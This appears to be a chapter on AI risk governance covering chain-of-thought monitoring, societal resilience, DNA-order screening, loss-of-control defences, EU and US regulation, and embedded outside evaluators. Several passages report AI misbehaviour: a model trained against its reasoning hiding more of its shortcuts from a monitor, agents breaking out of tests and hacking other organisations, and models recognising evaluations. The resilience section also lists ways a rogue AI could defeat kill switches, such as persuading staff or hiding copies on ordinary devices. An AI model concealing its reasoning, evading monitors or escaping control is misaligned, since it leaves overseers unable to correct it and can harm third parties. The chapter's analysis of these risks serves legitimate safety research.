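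In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

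Suppose a monitor reads only the model's reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there, but no others. It would miss about 11 of 100 shortcuts at the start. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 by the end, and the monitor would miss about 46. A developer who judged the penalty by the model's reasoning might conclude that it was working very well, even though the number of undetected shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

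Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made them disappear in the first. The experiment was small, and larger models might respond differently.

Anthropic has made the same kind of error as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, describes several incidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). One worry in the post is that companies sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could pass on the habit of concealment. According to the post, the errors did less damage to Anthropic's safety case than they might have, because the company did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it assessed their risks.

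The simplest remedy is to keep the layers separate, so that nothing in training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. But the incidents show that an engineering error can connect two layers without anyone noticing, and testing each layer on its own might not reveal the connection.

### Society as the outer layer

All the protections so far depend on AI developers. Society can add independent ones, which will not necessarily fail when a developer makes a mistake.

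Sandberg returned to this subject with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Daniel in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They distinguished three layers of protection against any catastrophe, whether or not it involves AI. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

The chance of extinction is then the chance that a catastrophe starts, times the chance that it becomes global if it starts, times the chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves the chance of extinction, so it makes little sense to put all effort into prevention while there are still easy ways to improve the other layers.

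This calculation does not assume that the layers are independent, because each number is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But that makes the numbers harder to estimate. A government may know how well its emergency services cope with ordinary cyberattacks, but it needs to know how well they would cope with an attack by an AI that had already got past its developer's safeguards.

Work on AI often uses "resilience" more broadly. Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, which includes much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called response.

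Bernardi and colleagues made the case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Better chips and methods make it steadily cheaper to build an AI with any given ability. A government may be able to control access to a dangerous ability while only a few companies can build it, but the control weakens as more people can. Society then has to reduce the harm that the ability causes once it is widely available. Bernardi and colleagues described three ways to do so, which a voice-cloning scam can illustrate:

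- **Avoidance** makes harmful use less likely. Police prosecute the fraudsters, and voice-cloning services check who their customers are.
- **Defence** stops the use from causing harm. An employee who gets an urgent call from the boss about a payment rings back on a known number.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The bank freezes the transfer and refunds the victim.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. A safeguard that only the leading companies apply may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or less. The 2025 version grouped research topics into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds societal resilience as a fourth group because the growth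 in incidents has shown that prevention is not enough.

Cybersecurity shows how quickly such a need can arise. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models increased the number of known vulnerabilities in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Whether this helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how fast organisations can repair their software. For example, a hospital gains little from the discovery of a vulnerability if attackers can exploit it the next day and the hospital takes months to install the update.

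The same document also gives a reason to keep pursuing prevention, which is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but developers lacked the incentives to use them. In those cases, making developers use those methods would probably have taken fewer resources than preparing everyone else for the consequences.

### Who pays for resilience?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit on AI safety. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its last chapter on managing risks ends with societal resilience. According to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the report explains that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits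 are widely spread.

For example, suppose a water company could protect its control systems for $10 million. It would expect to save $6 million in damage to its own business, and its customers would save $20 million. Society would gain $16 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so it has no financial reason to go ahead unless somebody pays it or requires it to. Resilience therefore has the same difficulty as the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and may need a similar collective remedy.

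Efforts so far are uneven and largely untested. Gandhi and colleagues developed a framework for measuring how well a society can handle risks from AI, and tried it only on Australia. It covers vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping (the means to absorb and recover from a shock) and adaptation (longer-term changes that reduce the risk). Simons and colleagues adapted it to companies that supply AI agents and applied it to public documents from Microsoft. The adapted version could help compare what companies promise, but documents are weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency.

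Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies have used the term while arguing against regulation, and it can imply that harmful technology is inevitable and that the people exposed to it are responsible for adjusting. This objection is fair when resilience is an alternative to rules for developers, but weaker when both are layers of the same defence. Some resilience measures are also themselves rules for companies.

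### Screening DNA orders

One of the most concrete measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same. Many suppliers therefore use software to compare requested sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff examine the order and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

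AI has made DNA screening more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a user can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. DNA screening does not depend on which model a customer used, or whether they used one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include worldwide screening among their research priorities for biological security.

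Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous projects and screening independently stops 90% of the rest. Together they let 1% through. If the attackers switch to a model without safeguards, ten times as many projects get through, but screening still stops 90%.

Screening has had large gaps in practice. In an experiment that the FBI approved, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening by most of the industry may achieve little until the others join. Suppliers that screen voluntarily also spend money on it and may lose customers to competitors.

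AI can weaken screening as well. In a study led by Microsoft researchers, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins. The new versions were hard for screening software to recognise, though the tools predicted that many would still work. After an update by its developers, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The same AI abilities could therefore help someone both plan a weapon and disguise the order, so two layers of defence that seem independent could fail for the same reason.

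The terms also overlap in this case. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues count screening as part of societal resilience, but in the scheme of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues it would be prevention, because it stops an outbreak before it starts. Early detection and fast vaccine production would count as response if an outbreak began anyway. Both also help against natural diseases, so they are worth having even if nobody uses AI to make a pathogen.

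### Does resilience help against a decisive strategic advantage?

Vaccine factories and emergency services would not stop an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, and it could probably take them over. Resilience could help against such an AI only by making that advantage harder to obtain.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that resilience could make recovery possible, though still very expensive, in some cases of loss of control where it would otherwise be impossible. The paper uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. How large an advantage an AI needs for it to be decisive depends on what the AI has to overcome, so people may be able to raise that threshold by making society more resilient.

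Gruetzemacher suggests that people could design the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity supply that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide so that they can always be cut off. Robots might stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from a facility under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power stations might have physical switches that no software could override, and need two people on site to restart them. These safeguards would rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any AI, however intelligent.

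Reserves of food, medicine and backup power are also part of the argument, because they would make governments more willing to act against a rogue AI. Containing one might require shutting down data centres, communications or even the power grid. If that would leave millions of people without food or medicine, leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher adds that, with such reserves in place, an AI considering a takeover might be less confident of success and decide against it.

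Gruetzemacher thinks such measures are easier to achieve than a pause in AI development or a solution to alignment. That seems right for food reserves and emergency switches, which would also help in wars and natural disasters. It is less clear for a lock in every robot, because manufacturers in every country would have to install it.

There are also several ways in which resilience could fail against a very capable AI:

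- **Persuasion.** An AI might talk people into giving it the codes or leaving the switches alone. Gruetzemacher accepts that security engineering would leave this route open and aims to make the AI depend on such uncertain methods.
- **Detection.** A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. An AI planning a treacherous turn might give no warning. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the framework.
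- **Survival.** Copies of the AI might stay hidden on ordinary devices and start again when the power returned. One proposal is to hunt them with another AI, but this hunter would probably need to be as free of restrictions as its target.
- **Dependence.** If people had come to rely on AI for food, money and defence, they might be unable to agree to switch it off even though they had the means.

The time gained through resilience also depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose that better defences mean an AI must be four times as capable to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This delays the AI by about seven months if capability doubles every 3.6 months, or by four years if it doubles every two years. Defences that rest on a real physical limit might last longer, but an AI could still look for a way around them. Against a rapidly improving AI, resilience is therefore mainly a way to gain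 time for other measures.

Bostrom's argument that sanctions cannot restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage still holds, because resilience works only before the AI has one. But the outcome may stay open for long periods and for many possible AIs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will escape human control in this way, put resilience at the centre of their policy proposals for other reasons. Hardly anyone has built the defences that Gruetzemacher describes. They would require a complete list of the conditions under which people could still regain control, experts to update it, and someone with the authority to make power companies and robot manufacturers comply. Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage it.

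## Regulation and international agreement since 2022

Only governments could make power companies and robot manufacturers install the safeguards that Gruetzemacher describes. In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulating AGI but thought governments were unlikely to do so soon. They listed hurdles that might defeat regulation. Nobody could define AGI, and developers could hide their work. Politicians might not act before an obvious breakthrough, and treaties might take longer to negotiate than AGI took to build. States would compete, and lobbyists would shape the rules. Since then, politicians have regulated AI without defining AGI, but rivalry between states is still a serious obstacle.

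### Political will before an "AGI Sputnik"

Sotala and Yampolskiy were pessimistic partly because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. Goertzel and Pitt thought it might take an "AGI Sputnik" to move governments.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was not an artificial general intelligence, but anyone could try it, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google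 DeepMind and Anthropic, so politicians could no longer assume that experts considered the risk far-fetched.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

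This political will did not last everywhere. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A month later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Paris. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The original Sputnik is a mixed precedent. The United States founded NASA within a year of the launch, but the main treaty on the peaceful use of space took a decade. If a breakthrough convinces governments that AGI is possible, they may also try to build it first.

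Attention returned in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Political will exists, but it seems to rise and fall with incidents and elections.

### Regulating AI without defining AGI

Goertzel and Pitt saw no clear line between narrow AI and AGI. They thought governments were unlikely to regulate something so vague and profitable because of speculative long-term risks. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by attaching duties to features officials can check.

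The EU AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It classes some of these as posing "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that they could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

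The Commission can also add a smaller model to the category, for instance because it has many users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models, much like the expert body in Wilson's proposed treaty. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, provided neither the European Parliament nor the member states object.

California took a similar approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The table compares what the two laws require of the largest developers.

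| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's decision | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
| Which developers | Any that supply such a model in the EU | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model |
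| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 | January 2026 |

The European law is stricter than California's SB 53. It requires developers to reduce risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to say how they manage risks and then do what they said. The European penalties are also far larger. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million in California. However, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which may uncover problems that a company would rather not publish.

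Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

The lack of a definition was therefore a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2014, because lawmakers needed only a reason to start examining a model. Deciding when a developer must stop is harder. A training threshold measures the resources used to train a model, not how dangerous it is, and the European code lets each company propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can challenge those criteria, but neither law specifies an ability that developers are forbidden to build.

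### Development that is easy to hide

Several writers covered in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey thought AGI would be much easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons. Some therefore suggested worldwide surveillance, perhaps with AI systems to analyse the recordings. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected strong political resistance to this. They also pointed out that cutting-edge research usually requires large investments, which less intrusive methods might detect.

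Training the most advanced models takes so many chips and so much electricity that governments know who the leading developers are and roughly where their data centres are. Finding out what happens inside those data centres is much harder.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

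The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

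The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks includes risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the duty applies to companies that have put a model on the European market, so a model used only inside a company might not be covered.

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that rules for AI applications would probably not extend to basic research on AGI. This gap matters more now that companies use their newest models to develop the next ones. An AI could speed up research, or break out of a test, months before it goes on sale.

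SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Some companies have also let outside evaluators work on their premises, which can reveal much more than a written summary.

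### Lobbying and the fight over state laws

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that regulation also needs some support from the people it regulates, because developers who consider the rules a nuisance may follow only the letter of the law. They expected interest groups to lobby both for and against faster development.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The following year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that was much weaker than Altman's proposal. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

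SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains neither the audits nor the shutdown requirement. Companies' opposition probably contributed to these omissions, though Newsom said he vetoed the earlier bill because a law aimed at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

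Much of the lobbying now concerns pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be costly and contradictory. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

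Newer proposals offer some federal regulation in exchange for pre-empting state laws. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

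A Senate draft would go further by giving developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

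Federal pre-emption could make regulation stronger if Congress passed something like the Senate draft, because no state can now stop a model's release nationwide. But it would leave a gap in regulation if the state laws lapsed before federal inspectors were ready. Even in three years, AI time horizons would double about ten times at the latest pace.

In the meantime, the federal system is voluntary. Trump's order of June 2026 invites companies to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order provides for a 30-day review but no power to approve or block a model's launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, they had not published it by September,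 so outsiders could not judge how demanding it was.

The companies are lobbying for different policies. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive regulation. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This fits the expectation that money would be spent both for and against regulation, but it also means that companies with a stake in the outcome finance much of the argument on both sides.

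### Treaties slower than the technology

Four years after ChatGPT's release, no treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so Goertzel and Pitt's worry about slow negotiations still applies. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members may exempt activities that protect national security, and each decides how far to apply the convention's rules to private companies.

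Diplomats have relied instead on declarations, which are much quicker because legislatures do not have to ratify them. The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 and wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

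- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness.** Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said the world might be approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

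Governments already know how to carry out parts of this plan. Inspectors can check whether a company reported an incident on time, and the European and Californian laws give some idea of what to ask for. The commitment to keep control is different. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the institute's leaders wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Governments that took this commitment seriously would therefore have to stop developers from building systems they could not control. Burnham's announcement does not say who would decide this, or what would happen to a country or company that refused.

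A declaration could still be useful if it led to common standards for testing and reporting, which a later treaty could make binding. But this process could take too long. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the declaration may be only a few months old by then.

### Rivalry between states

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a single country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and that limits on AGI research in one country might encourage others to go faster. They cited Shulman, who thought AGI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual, and Gubrud, who thought automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder.

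Relations between the United States and China give some support to both. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow China's military use of AI. But in November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

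An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick call, with technical details they could check, might prevent retaliation. The channel would reduce the structural risk of an accidental conflict, but it would not slow either country's development of AI.

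The leaders remained far apart at their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

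"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer once approved the list of targets from which an AI chooses. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at one whether a person will approve its launch. For now the understanding is a statement of intent, and both countries still have strong reasons to automate wherever speed gives them an advantage.

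### Deterring rival AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that states that cannot agree to hold back on AI might threaten one another into doing so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

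Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A state that built a superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.
3. They would have the means to do so. They could start with spying and hidden interference, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.
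4. Because every state knows this, none will make an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this kind of deterrence already roughly described the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggested that states agree on how conflicts over AI should escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Their strategy combined deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make their own country more competitive.

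Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes a darker version of the argument. James Miller had suggested that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected retaliation to kill most of its own population. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that giving states smaller and more predictable ways to respond would make the same fear a reason for restraint.

The main objection to the proposal is that states cannot clearly see when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is hard to miss. A state that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to act before it was built, based on research hidden in a rival's computers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that deterrence needs a red line that states can monitor and that leaves them time to respond, and that the proposal did not yet provide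 one.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to build a superintelligence. A spy agency would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. If the government attacked whenever the agency raised the alarm, about two attacks in three would be mistakes.

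Real agencies might do worse. Even METR's staff, who had Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign government would normally have much less evidence, and its rival might be trying to mislead it.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that deterrence often works without a precise red line, since a state that does not know how far it can go may stay well short of the limit. They can also point out that an unrestrained race also risks war. But uncertainty also makes an attacker more cautious, so the rival might reasonably expect that nobody would bomb a data centre on uncertain evidence. Better inspections would help, but states willing to allow them would already have much of what they needed for a treaty.

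### Enforcement and evidence of lower risk

The EU AI Act and SB 53 are both in force, but there is little enforcement to judge them by. As of early December 2026, the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the hacking incidents, and there is no known penalty under SB 53. The Commission's case will test both its powers and its willingness to use them against large American companies. If the research exemption protects the companies, lawmakers will know which part of the Act to change.

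Even strict enforcement of a law would not show that it makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose regulation cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a quiet decade would be little evidence that the regulation had worked. Researchers have to look at more frequent events, such as models escaping from tests or being stolen. Counts of these events can also mislead, because a duty to report incidents will make more of them public even if the real number is falling.

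These laws did not prevent the serious failures of 2026. Those incidents are weak evidence against regulation itself, because the Commission had no power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and the failures happened in testing that the Act may not cover. They suggest that disclosure rules and voluntary tests leave much to the developer's judgement.

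Most of these rules require companies to use safety methods that may not work on more powerful AI. In their letter to Burnham, which Faisal quotes, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that no reliable evidence suggests that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If they are right, a company could follow every rule and still lose control of its model. Regulators would then need the power to delay a system until someone finds a better method. In Europe, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market, but its power to stop a company from building and using one internally is much less certain.

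## Outside checks on AI companies

The review boards that scholars proposed before 2014 could have stopped a company from building a dangerous system, even for its own use. Posner's board could have forbidden projects, and Wilson's treaty would have had states use expert advice to regulate or suspend dangerous research. Sotala and Yampolskiy described a plan by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for a board that would also look for research that might lead to AGI, and could limit its funding, supervise it or ban it.

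The university boards that Yampolskiy and Fox took as their model are not very independent, because an American university usually appoints its own board, with at least one member from outside the university. But researchers cannot start a federally funded experiment until the board approves it, and federal rules enable the board to refuse even the university that appointed it.

No AI company answers to a board like this. Companies have instead written safety frameworks, invited outside evaluators and, in a few cases, adopted unusual ownership structures. They set up nearly all of these checks themselves and can change most of them.

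### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to certain safeguards if it finds them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that reliably block such requests. METR described the basic components of one kind of framework, the "responsible scaling policy", in September 2023, the same month Anthropic adopted the first one. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

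A company's own staff apply its framework. They can see almost everything, and the company decides how much of it to publish. A framework can stop a release, but the executives who decide whether a model has crossed the framework's threshold run the company that would lose revenue if it had.

Outsiders have found weaknesses in how companies make that judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR found too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

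METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so the review improved the published reasoning, but only after the model was on sale.

A similar problem arose in August. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report put AI's speed-up of its research at less than twofold. The confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without METR's review, nobody outside the company would have known how close the estimate was to two.

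### From informal pilots to embedded assessors

Evaluators used to have much less access. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit because it consisted of informal pilots. Later evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo thought testing the finished model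 could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, as METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence went into the public version, but had no editorial control over that version.

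After the breaches that came to light that summer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), several companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October and compared it to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks.

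OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings). The terms differ a good deal. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes METR's terms at Anthropic, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the others.

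| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can, using company laptops and internal tools | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past records |
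| What they can publish | Their own findings, minus narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Public reports, including the limits on their work | Findings about released models only, minus confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

In each case, the company chose the assessor. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends, and decides whether they may see more than it has already agreed to. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

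An assessor at OpenAI might still stop a release indirectly. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI gave this committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so it is the closest existing equivalent of a review board. But its members are Foundation directors, and no public authority appoints them.

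### What readers of the reports can learn

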